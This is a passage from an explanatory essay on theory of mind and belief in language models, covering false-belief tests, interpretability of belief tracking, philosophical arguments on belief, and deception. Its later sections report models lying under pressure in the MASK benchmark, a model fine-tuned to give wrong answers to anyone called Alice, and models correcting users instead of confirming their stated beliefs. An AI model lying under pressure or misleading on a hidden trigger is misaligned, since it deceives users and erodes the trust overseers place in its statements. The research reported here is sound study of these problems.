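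- whether the first character was present when the object moved
- whether the last sentence mentioned a belief ("John thinks the book is in the…") or an action ("John looks for the book in the…")
- which place the story mentioned first
- which place it mentioned most recently

The passages mention each place equally often, and the versions balance the order, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the place mentioned most often or most recently. The versions in which the character sees the move serve the same purpose as Ullman's transparent bag, because a model that always predicts that the character is mistaken will get them wrong.

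Trott and colleagues did not have to rely on the models' written answers. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible endings:

log odds = ln P(starting place) − ln P(end place)

Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.06 and "basket" 0.02. The log odds are ln(0.06 ÷ 0.02) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A positive number means that the model rates "box" as more likely than "basket", which is right if John was away and wrong if he saw the move.

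In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, the average was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. In an earlier study, 613 people each read one passage, and about 82.7% of them chose the right place. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions made a clear difference.

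The study also bears on how people acquire the ability. Some psychologists think children learn about minds partly from language, for example by hearing adults talk about what people think and know. A language model learns almost entirely from text, so its performance suggests how much of the ability could come from the statistics of language. Trott and colleagues tested whether knowing if the character had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after accounting for a model's log odds. It helped a great deal for all 41 models. The model that best matched people explained only 26% of the variation in their answers across passages.

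These results suggest that some of the human ability can be learned from text, though none of these models learned all of it that way. Most of the models had also read far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, so people must either learn more from each sentence or have other sources, such as social life or innate abilities. The choice of models limits this inference, because accuracy rose with model size and Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial systems, whose training is too little known. A larger model trained only on text might close the gap, which would weaken the case for other sources.

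*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models, including some newer ones, on the same 192 passages and analyzed the two kinds of story separately. Larger models did better when the character held a false belief but worse when the character had seen the move and so held a true belief. An average over both kinds would have hidden this. Adults also find the true-belief passages slightly harder, but the difference is much bigger in models.

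The word "thinks" explains part of the pattern. It made models more likely to choose the place where the object had been, which improved their accuracy on false-belief stories and reduced it on the others. People often say "Alex thinks the shop is open" when they doubt that it is, and "Alex knows" when they have no doubt, so a model can learn from ordinary text to expect a mistake after "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues followed one model, OLMo 2, through training and found that the effect appeared during pretraining. Training models to follow instructions weakened it, but further training in reasoning strengthened it. They also found a direction in the activations that corresponds to "think", and steering along it changed the answers, so the association helps cause them.

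People are subject to this effect too. In Trott and colleagues' data, "thinks" swayed people about as much as the typical model, but the character's presence or absence affected people far more than any model. Language statistics could therefore explain how people respond to the word, but not their full response to what the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack a real ability to reason about beliefs, since that ability could exist alongside the association and sometimes be overridden by it. Still, the effect means that a high score on false-belief stories alone is poor evidence of such an ability, and that Ullman's complaint applies to more than GPT-3.5.

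### How a model keeps track of who knows what

A model that gets such stories right might be using a systematic method or a large collection of associations. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for a systematic method inside Llama 3 70B, and they report similar results for two other models. In one of their very simple stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, and "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup.

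The method they found relies on what they call lookbacks. A cloakroom works in a similar way. The attendant puts one copy of a number on the coat and gives the other to its owner, then later matches the two copies to find the coat. In the model, two matching pieces of information end up at different words, and the later one lets the network find the earlier one and fetch whatever is stored beside it. For the question about Bob and the bottle, the steps are:

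1. The network marks each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink. The marks for the characters and objects are at their own words in roughly layers 20 to 34 of the network's 80.
2. Copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle move to the word "beer", which also carries its own mark. By layers 33 to 38, this word holds a record that links the first character, the first object and the first drink.
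3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and copies of their marks reach the end of the prompt. The network matches them to the record at "beer" and fetches the mark "first drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
4. The end of the prompt carries this mark, without the word itself, through layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses the mark to find the first drink in the story and fetches the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

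Prakash and colleagues tested each step by copying activations from one story into another. In one experiment, the original was the story about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, and the question was about Carla's cup, so the answer was "coffee". In the second story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, so the answer was "tea". When they copied the activations after layer 56 at the end of the prompt from the second story into the first, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. This is the expected result if the activations already contain the answer by that layer.

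When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". It would not have given this answer for either story alone. It did so because the copied activations meant "first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the first. The proposed method predicts this answer, but there would be no reason to expect it if the model only associated names with drinks.

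Similar experiments located the earlier steps. Swapping the records at the two drinks made the model give the other drink. Swapping the marks at the characters and objects had this effect only when Prakash and colleagues held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of each mark changed together and still matched, just as the two halves of a cloakroom ticket still match if someone changes the number on both.

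A third lookback deals with what the characters see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the network creates a mark at that sentence for the relation between them. One copy of the mark stays there, and another moves to the words of the question. Between layers 24 and 31 the network matches the copies and fetches information about Carla, which lets it answer questions about what Bob believes is in her cup. To check this, the researchers took activations from a version of the story in which Bob could see Carla and put them into one in which he couldn't. Replacing only the activations at the sentence about seeing changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those at the question and answer words changed it from layer 31 onwards. In the layers between, only replacing both changed the answer, because the two copies have to match.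 Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information this lookback fetches, although their results fit with it being Carla's mark.

This is good evidence that the models use a general method, at least in these stories, but it is less clear how much of the method concerns belief. Most of it would work equally well for answering "What did Bob put in the bottle?", since it binds people to things and things to their contents. The part that handles seeing is closer to theory of mind, because it changes the model's answer about Bob's belief without changing what is in the cup. But Bob usually goes from knowing nothing about the cup to knowing the truth, while Maxi has a definite belief that is wrong. Prakash and colleagues did find that the mechanism generalised to BigToM, an existing set of theory-of-mind stories. All the experiments used stories that the models had answered correctly, so they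 give little evidence about why models fail.

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true according to a character, and whether it was true from the model's own point of view. In Maxi's story, a probe for his belief should score "the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" as true, and a probe for the model's view should score it as false. The probes succeeded, and editing the activations along their directions considerably changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions. This is some evidence that the model uses these representations, which Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief-like state. However, the model's "own point of view" in these stories is whatever the narrator has said is true, which need not be anything the model believes about the world. Bortoletto and colleagues later found that such representations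 are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, whereas a person's idea of what Maxi believes should not change when the instructions are reworded.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

A household assistant might correctly say that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, but not tell him it has moved when he goes to get it. Researchers call the ability to answer questions about other minds literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them functional theory of mind. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two the literal–functional gap. Gu and colleagues (2024) also reported a gap between the mental states that models infer and how they use them.

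The passages about John and the book may contain a small example. In the false-belief versions, models did better at completing "John thinks the book is in the…" than at saying where he would go to get it, although both answers depend on the same belief. A model could have worked out John's belief and failed to apply it to his actions. But the word "thinks" makes models more likely to predict a mistaken belief in any story, so the better score may be due to that word alone.

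A more direct test makes the model a participant. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play the inspection game. The player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. To score well, the employee had to anticipate the employer's choice. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player and accounted for the player adapting to it, so a predictable player would lose points.

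GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from the human average. Under the same instructions, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, a DeepSeek model 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2. When Sohail and colleagues told these three models to predict the employer's choice first, their scores rose to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4, and GPT-4.1 also performed about as well as people.

The prompt may have closed a literal–functional gap for GPT-4.1 by getting it to use predictions it could already make, since it predicted the employer correctly more often than chance. DeepSeek and Gemini also earned more with the prompt, but DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance, so the prompt must have helped them in some other way. It may have made them less predictable, since the groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more.

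Sohail and colleagues also used a version of rock-paper-scissors that replaced the usual moves with letters, so that models could not rely on habits from the familiar game. Each player played 40 rounds against each of three opponents, which reasoned at different depths. GPT-5 adjusted how far ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent, and did better than people. Familiarity with a type of story does not easily explain this result, because the right move depended on what the opponent had been doing.

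The games are still quite different from the Maxi story. A player can sometimes succeed by learning which choices are rewarded, without considering what the opponent thinks. To check for this, Sohail and colleagues compared the players' choices with the predictions of several mathematical models, from one that learns only from rewards to one that anticipates how the opponent will react. People's choices in the inspection game best fitted the model that anticipates reactions. But even a player who does this has a fixed set of moves and gets a score after every round. An assistant that sees Maxi heading for the wrong cupboard has to notice, without being asked, that his belief matters and that it should tell him.

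## Does a model have the concept of belief?

When Maxi opens the blue cupboard and finds no chocolate, he is surprised because he realises that his belief was false. Donald Davidson thought that only creatures capable of this kind of surprise have beliefs. If he was right, a language model that doesn't understand what a belief is can't have beliefs, however well it predicts where Maxi will look.

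### Surprise and the idea of being wrong

Davidson made the argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised to find that the world is not as she took it to be.
2. To be surprised in this way, she must recognise that she was mistaken.
3. To recognise that, she needs the concept of belief, because she has to understand that how she takes the world to be can differ from how it is.
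4. Only someone who shares a language with others can have this concept.
5. Therefore only language users have beliefs.

The link between the concept and language is the least obvious part. Davidson, in *Indeterminism and Antirealism*, argues that a creature on its own would have no basis for the idea of being wrong. Suppose a learner points at a bird and asks what it is, and her companion says it is a cormorant. If she later calls a heron a cormorant, he can correct her. They are reacting to the same bird and to each other, and Davidson thinks a reaction can be right or wrong only within such a triangle.

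The argument implies that dogs and babies have no beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies, who examines it in *Davidson’s Master Argument*, thinks it fails on each of three readings of "concept of belief":

- **Attributing false beliefs to others.** Two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed" and plainly have beliefs, but they usually fail false-belief tasks. If even infants can attribute false beliefs, as some psychologists think, then the ability doesn't depend on language.
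- **Grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be.** In an experiment by Wynn, five-month-old babies saw a toy go behind a screen, followed by a second toy. When the screen came down, they looked longer if only one toy was there. They seem to have been surprised more than a year before they could talk, and monkeys react in a similar way.
- **Attributing beliefs to oneself and others, without a full grasp of how they can be false.** Roskies allows that this may require language, but finds no clear argument that a believer has to be able to think about its own beliefs.

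A defender of Davidson can reply that a baby can look longer without realising that she was mistaken. She might register that the scene doesn't match her expectation without thinking about the expectation itself. But the defender then concedes that the baby expected two toys, and that expectation already looks very much like a belief.

Davidson did not try to settle whether computers could be rational. Unlike the baby, a language model has language but perhaps no surprise. During training, it does at least register mismatches between its predictions and the text. Researchers measure these with surprisal, defined as −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gave "Sun" a probability of 0.98, the surprisal of "Sun" is about 0.02. If it gave "Jupiter" 0.001, the surprisal of "Jupiter" is about 6.9. Training then adjusts the weights so that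 the predictions fit the text better, much as the baby trusts what she sees over what she expected.

If looking longer is enough to count as surprise, high surprisal may be enough too. But then a simple program that corrects its temperature forecasts each evening would also count as surprised, and nobody would credit it with the concept of belief. A coding agent comes closer when, after a test fails, it writes that it was wrong about the fault and looks in another file. It is harder to tell whether the agent understands what being wrong is or has only learned what programmers write at such moments.

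The dispute affects what the experiments can show. If Davidson is right, a model that doesn't understand what belief is has no beliefs, even if it has language. On Roskies's view, a model could have beliefs without the concept, as babies do.

### What the concept involves

Someone who fully understands belief knows that beliefs can be false, that a person can believe something without knowing it, and that people act on what they believe. She also knows that she has beliefs herself.

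The strongest evidence that models have the concept of belief comes from tests of whether they understand that beliefs can be false, such as the Maxi story and its variants. Recent models have clearly improved on these tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people on false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people, and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 55 points below them.

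A high score might still come from familiarity with the test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a story is "a classic example of a false belief test". A student who recognises a type of exam question can often answer it by a memorised method, whether or not she understands the subject. An examiner would test her understanding with a question that the method doesn't cover.

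### Confirming what a user believes

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact. Its benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from true statements and versions altered to be false. In one task, a user writes that she believes cracking her knuckles will give her arthritis, then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. Models confirmed 92.1% of users' true beliefs but only 54.4% of their false ones. They confirmed 80.7% of false beliefs held by a third person, such as James or Mary.

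A later version of the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covered 24 models. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models confirmed that a third person held a false belief 95% of the time, but did so only 62.6% of the time when the belief was the user's own. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.2% on users' false beliefs, GPT-4o 64.4% and DeepSeek R1 14.4%. Suzgun and colleagues do not appear to have published scores for models released in 2026.

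A missing concept of belief can't explain DeepSeek R1's low score on this part of KaBLE, because the questions can be answered without that concept. If someone said "I glorp that it is raining" and asked whether they glorped it, a person who had never heard the word "glorp" could still answer correctly. Models seem to get these questions wrong because they tend to correct people. James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he says he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and asks what fraction he believes they use, the model responds that the 10% figure is a myth.

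Differences between older and newer models also point to a habit. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the study, compares models released before GPT-4o with GPT-4o and later models. When a third person's belief was false instead of true, accuracy fell by 15.5% in the older models and by only 1.6% in the newer ones. For users' own beliefs, the drop shrank only slightly, from 38.6% to 34.3%. If both drops came from a poor grasp of belief, they should have shrunk together. Dolan reports that the researchers suspect the cause is training that puts accuracy and helpfulness first.

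Zou nevertheless concludes that models, including those trained to reason, lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to. The two explanations are compatible. A tutor who corrects a pupil's every mistake may know what the pupil thinks, but if she never uses that knowledge, the pupil is no better off than with a tutor who doesn't know. Small changes in wording also affect scores. When the question was whether the user "really" believed the false claim, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. The scoring accepted both "yes" and "undeterminable", so the model was probably often telling users that they did not believe what they had just said they believed.

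The evidence on knowledge is weaker. Someone can believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, but nobody can know it, because it is false. According to Dolan, models given a false claim introduced by "I know" rarely pointed out the contradiction and usually just checked or rejected the claim. Most people would do the same, though, because the false claim is a more pressing problem than the verb. KaBLE also has questions such as whether a statement is true if James knows that Mary knows it, but a model can answer these from its own information about the statement, without considering what "know" means. The models' explanations are better evidence than their answers, since some relied on the rule that whatever is known is true, while others dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. Models do seem to have learned some of the difference between knowing and believing from ordinary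 text, since the word "thinks" makes them expect a mistake.

### Moore's paradox

Belief is also supposed to explain what people say. In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it. Moore argued that someone who asserts that it is raining implies that she believes it, which the second half of the sentence then denies. If she is only reading the words aloud, she implies nothing about her beliefs, and the absurdity disappears.

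*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used Moore's paradox to test 11 openly available models and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers wrote 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models judged whether a speaker who sincerely said each sentence made sense. With one exception, they ranked the sentences as people do, with Moore's kind ("but I don't believe that") between the ordinary sentence and the contradiction. Rewording the second half made little difference, so the models had not simply memorised a bad string of words.

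Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence the same but had Robin read the first part from a worksheet. Her teacher has asked each pupil to read out a sentence and add a comment. Robin reads out that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. Models accepted her words more often than when she asserted them, by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and by 40 without. The classroom setting alone could not explain the rise, because it increased acceptance of the ordinary sentence by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on her worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

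These judgements look like an understanding of what assertion has to do with belief. To find out where they came from, Zheng and colleagues asked each model two further kinds of question. As a speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was to say various things in each of twelve situations. As a listener, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. Someone who interprets Robin by thinking about what speakers do should combine the two like this:

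P(situation | words) ∝ P(situation) × P(words | situation)

Suppose Robin could be in one of two situations. In the first, she is standing in front of a glass skywalk that engineers have shown is safe, but she believes it isn't. In the second, she is reading from a worksheet. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the situations are equally likely, and that the chance of her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" is 0 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Multiplying each chance by the probability of its situation gives 0.5 × 0 = 0 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a listener who hears the sentence should be certain that she is reading.

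As speakers, most models followed the rule that one should assert only what one believes. They expected Robin to say that the skywalk was not safe, despite the engineers' evidence, and never to say the Moorean sentence. But as listeners, the same models often accepted that the frightened Robin might have said it. Depending on the model family, they did this in 2–34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers without reasoning, and in 27–58% with reasoning. When reasoning about the sense judgements, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models apply a learned rule about such sentences and do not work out what the speaker must believe.

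The mismatch is real, but people might show it too. A listener who hears an odd sentence has to explain it somehow, and a frightened person on a skywalk is a fairly natural explanation. Zheng and colleagues did not give people the speaker and listener tasks, so this comparison is untested. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. A model that recalls Moore's account may also understand it, since most philosophers learned about the paradox from a book.

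### Applying the concept to oneself

The Robin example concerns another person's beliefs rather than the model's own. Chatbots often write "I believe", but a network trained on human sentences would produce the phrase whether or not it had any concept of itself as a believer. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore tested how models use information about their own and others' beliefs.

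He gave 28 models a text-based game in which the model is player A, with B as a teammate and C and D as opponents. The players watch objects go in and out of containers in a room, and anyone who leaves the room misses what happens there. At the end, the game names a player who will have to say what is in one of the containers, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what a container holds or ask someone, losing half a point either way, or it can pass and lose nothing. For example, if the ball in the bag was swapped for a banana after B left, the model should tell B, but it should pass if B saw the swap.

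Six capable models, answering without written reasoning, correctly reported a mistaken teammate's belief 99.7% of the time. But models without reasoning chose correctly only 64.3% of the time when they had to inform a mistaken teammate and leave alone one who was already right. A common error was telling a teammate something he already believed, much like the habit of correcting people in KaBLE. The score rose to 97.4% when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of who knew what. The models evidently understood how beliefs should affect the choice but had trouble keeping track of those beliefs while choosing.

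The results were worse when the model had to recognise its own ignorance. Suppose the model sees a stapler go into the bag and then leaves while player B is still in the room. The stapler may no longer be there, so if the model has to answer the question, it should ask B. No model did notably better than chance at this without reasoning, and newer models did no better than older ones. The ten people Ackerman tested found it about as easy as the other tasks. Simply asking the models who knew what, instead of having them act, did not help much. The six models were right about their teammate's knowledge 95.0% of the time and about their own only 61.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 52.5%, barely above guessing, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 77.5%.

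Player A is a character in a story, so this failure does not concern the network's own beliefs. But a chatbot is in much the same position in real life, because the world has changed since its training ended and it has to recognise that what it learned may be out of date. Children also find this kind of self-knowledge difficult. Ackerman cites research in which a similar ability appeared only after the age of five, later than children could pass the Maxi task.

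Several recent models matched people on the task when they could write out their reasoning first. Models that called the player "I" in their reasoning tended to do better than those that wrote "you", although some that used "I" very often kept writing that they knew the answer. Reasoning may help because it puts the relevant facts into the text, as Ackerman's list did. When he made models follow more changes in what the characters believed, they did worse on tasks about other players, as one would expect if they were tracking those beliefs step by step. Models that reasoned about their own knowledge did not get worse. Ackerman takes this as tentative evidence that they solve the problem some other way, perhaps by applying a rule about who has left the room.

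## Does a model understand deception?

Maxi is wrong about the chocolate because nobody told him it had moved. Suppose instead that he asks his mother, who wants the chocolate to last until Sunday, and she tells him it is still in the blue cupboard. To understand her lie, an observer has to track where the chocolate is, where she thinks it is, and where she wants Maxi to think it is. Stories about deception are therefore a harder test of whether a model understands belief than stories about simple mistakes. Whether a model can itself lie is a separate question. On the usual definition, it can lie only if it has beliefs.

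### Lying, misleading, deceiving and bullshitting

Suppose that Nora is selling a car whose gearbox slips, and a buyer asks her about it.

Nora lies if she knows about the fault and says "The gearbox is fine." *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the hearer to accept as true. Under this definition, Nora would still be lying if her brother had repaired the gearbox that morning without telling her, but not if she had never noticed the fault.

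A car seller misleads a buyer if she truthfully says "I drove it to work every day last year" and he wrongly concludes that the gearbox works. She might say this only because she is proud of the car, and mislead him by accident. To mislead him deliberately, she has to expect him to draw the wrong conclusion.

She can also deceive him without speaking, for example by turning up the radio on the test drive so that he doesn't hear the gears. In ordinary usage she has deceived him only if he ends up with a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if he sees through it. AI researchers often count the attempt itself as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome.

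The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. Nora bullshits if she has never checked the gearbox and says it is fine because that sells cars. She doesn't need to believe anything about the gearbox. On Frankfurt's account, she hides from the buyer that the truth has no influence on what she says.

| What Nora does | Must she have a belief about the gearbox? | Must she have a view of the buyer's mind? |
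|---|---|---|
| Lies: "The gearbox is fine" | Yes, that it is faulty | Yes, she intends him to believe her |
| Misleads by accident | No | No |
| Misleads deliberately with a true remark | Yes, that it is faulty | Yes, about what he will infer |
| Deceives strategically with the radio | Yes, that it is faulty | Yes, about what he would otherwise notice |
| Bullshits: "The gearbox is fine", unchecked | No | Usually, that he will assume she knows |

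Some deception requires no beliefs. Smith and colleagues borrow a classification from research on animals, in which a stick insect deceives predators just by looking like a twig. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is a harder case. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that researchers had fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. They think it was probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

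### Understanding a white lie

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand lies people tell out of kindness. For example, a man turns down an invitation by claiming to have a restaurant reservation, because he doesn't want to hurt the host's feelings. One friend knows the whole story, another knows only that there is no reservation, and the host knows only what he told her. Liu and colleagues wrote 100 outlines like this and had GPT-4o expand them, one step at a time, into conversations that characters leave and rejoin. They then asked models whether the man's statement was true, why he made it, who was in a position to tell this lie, and who could detect it.

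Twelve people answered a sample of the questions and scored above 85% on every task. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 did much worse. Even the best model recognised both the falsehood and the speaker's reason for it in fewer than half of the cases.

DeepSeek-V3 recognised the lie 79.4% of the time when a character stated the truth outright, for example by saying that there was no reservation, but only 34.8% of the time when it had to infer the lie from the speaker's reasons. It picked the right motive in 65.2% of these harder conversations, so in at least 30% of them it chose the correct reason for lying without recognising that the statement was a lie. The percentages imply that there were only 23 harder conversations, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

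Multiple-choice options also helped. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but gave it in its own words only 26–36% of the time, depending on how Liu and colleagues scored the answers. People did not take the open-ended version, and the automatic scoring may have rejected some good answers. Still, a drop this large suggests that the model often picked out a plausible motive from the list that it would not have produced unaided.

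Models did much better on familiar lies, such as telling a child that Santa is real or giving a comforting explanation of a death. A reader can tell that these are false without working out who knows what, so success on them is weak evidence that a model understands the liar. The trouble with invented reservations suggests that much of this success came from familiarity. GPT-4o correctly answered 69–74% of the questions about what one character thinks another believes, but correctly listed the characters who could detect the lie less than 9% of the time. People had to produce the same complete lists, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain the failure. The failure resembles the literal–functional gap, since the model could report beliefs but did not use them. Newer models have improved a great deal on false-belief tests and may do better here too.

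### Irony, faux pas and real liars

Irony seems to have been easier. Strachan and colleagues, who compared GPT-4 with people on false-belief stories, also found that it matched or beat people on irony and misdirection. It did worse on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, such as calling the curtains ugly in front of the friend who has just bought them. GPT-4 often gave no definite answer when asked whether the speaker knew whose curtains they were, because this wasn't in the story. When asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it usually answered correctly. Its low score on faux pas was therefore due more to caution than to a poor grasp of what the speaker knew.

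Detecting real liars is a different task, because nobody tells the listener what the truth is. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review put people's average accuracy at about 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Markowitz and Levine (2025) found that language models judging interrogations called most statements lies, so they caught most of the liars but disbelieved most of the honest speakers. A high score on lies therefore means little without the score on true statements. Lie detection is also a poor test of understanding, because people know what lying is and why others do it, yet they detect it barely better than chance.

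Games can test understanding of deception when players have a reason to hide something. Smolin and Wilder's Werewolf results concern how consistent a model's suspicions are, not whether they are right. In Sohail and colleagues' games, players had to anticipate an opponent but could not communicate, so nobody could lie.

### How MASK separates a lie from a mistake

A chatbot that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying. Many honesty tests don't separate the two, so a model can seem to become more honest just by learning more facts. MASK, a benchmark built by Ren and colleagues, treats what a model says without pressure as its belief. It counts a lie when the model says something different under pressure, and an error when the belief differs from the truth.

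One of MASK's facts is that 11.4% of Americans were in poverty in 2020. Suppose a model gives this figure when asked directly, but writes "5%" when drafting a speech for a politician who wants good news. MASK counts that as a lie. If the model says 5% both times, it is honest but mistaken. If it says 5% when asked and 11.4% in the speech, the speech is accurate but the model has still lied, as Nora did when her brother had already repaired the gearbox.

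The procedure for a yes-or-no claim is as follows:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives it a reason to say something false.
2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the same claim three times, and then two related questions.
3. If these answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief about the claim, and so cannot lie about it.
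4. Another language model works out what each answer commits the first model to, and a program compares the results.

As a check, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

*The MASK Benchmark* tested 30 models on 1,500 scenarios. Among ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of scenarios, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. None of the leading models was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, because many answers were evasive. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, more likely to lie. In an online post about the paper, the researchers made only the weaker claim that honesty does not improve with scale.

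Later models differ widely in how often they lie. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 unpublished scenarios and gives each model an honesty score, the percentage of scenarios in which it did not lie. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 when reasoning at length, while a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.0 and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and the later Claude Mythos Preview 95.4%. Evasive answers and cases where the model shows no clear belief also count in its favour, and Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25–35% of responses, so a score of 95 does not mean that a model told the truth 95% of the time.

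MASK would count only some of Nora's possible deceptions as lies. It would count "The gearbox is fine" as a lie if she knew about the fault. If she talked about her drive to work instead, it would probably count her as evasive. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its creators accepted that it also treats lies of omission as evasion, although they too can manipulate what someone believes. If Nora had no settled belief about the gearbox, MASK would not count anything she said about it as a lie.

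The scoring also leaves out half of the definition of lying, the intention that the hearer believe the statement. Ren and colleagues rely on the scenarios to supply that intention and do not test for it. They offer some support from a follow-up experiment, in which they removed the pressure after GPT-4o had answered and asked it whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classed as either honest or lying. This shows that GPT-4o could recognise its statement as false afterwards. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was trying to deceive anyone at the time. GPT-4o could have reached the same verdict by rereading the conversation and comparing the statement with what it would now say, and a speaker can also know that a statement is false without meaning to deceive anyone, as an actor does.

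### Do chatbots bullshit instead?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that a chatbot's falsehoods should not be called lies or hallucinations. A liar has to care what the truth is in order to hide it, and someone who hallucinates is trying and failing to perceive the world. They argued that ChatGPT does neither, because its makers designed it to produce text that looks like human writing, whether or not the text is true. They defined soft bullshit as speech produced without concern for truth, and hard bullshit as speech that also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They concluded that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and perhaps hard bullshit if it has intentions.

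This argument fits a network that has only been pretrained. It is less convincing for a finished chatbot if Hofweber and colleagues are right that post-training for truthfulness can make truth part of what a model's internal states are for.

Another reply is that "soft bullshit" applies to too much. A random sentence generator also produces sentences without concern for truth, and so, arguably, does a parrot. Frankfurt's bullshitter is objectionable because she could care about the truth and doesn't. If a chatbot cannot care about anything, calling it indifferent adds little to saying that its output is unreliable. "Hard bullshit" is closer to what people usually mean by the word, but it requires intentions, so it is an odd charge for anyone who thinks a chatbot has no mind.

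MASK bears on the dispute without settling it. By its definition, the most capable models had accurate and consistent beliefs about more than 70% of the claims, so they had beliefs that their statements could contradict. But a model can contradict a belief without caring whether its statement is true. Nora might know that the gearbox slips and say it is fine out of habit, because she says so about every car. The rest of her behaviour would show whether she was lying. If the gearbox slips on hills, a liar will keep the test drive on flat roads, which a bullshitter has no reason to do. MASK scores a single statement, so it cannot show whether a model adjusts its other behaviour to support the falsehood.

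The same model may also lie on one subject and bullshit on another. The clearest candidates for bullshit are definite claims a model makes under pressure when its neutral answers show no stable belief. The honesty score groups these claims with polite refusals, so we can't use it to tell how common they are.

### What does the model believe while it is playing a part?

MASK measures a model's belief in one conversation and assumes that the model still holds that belief in another. Smith and colleagues think this assumption can fail in two ways.

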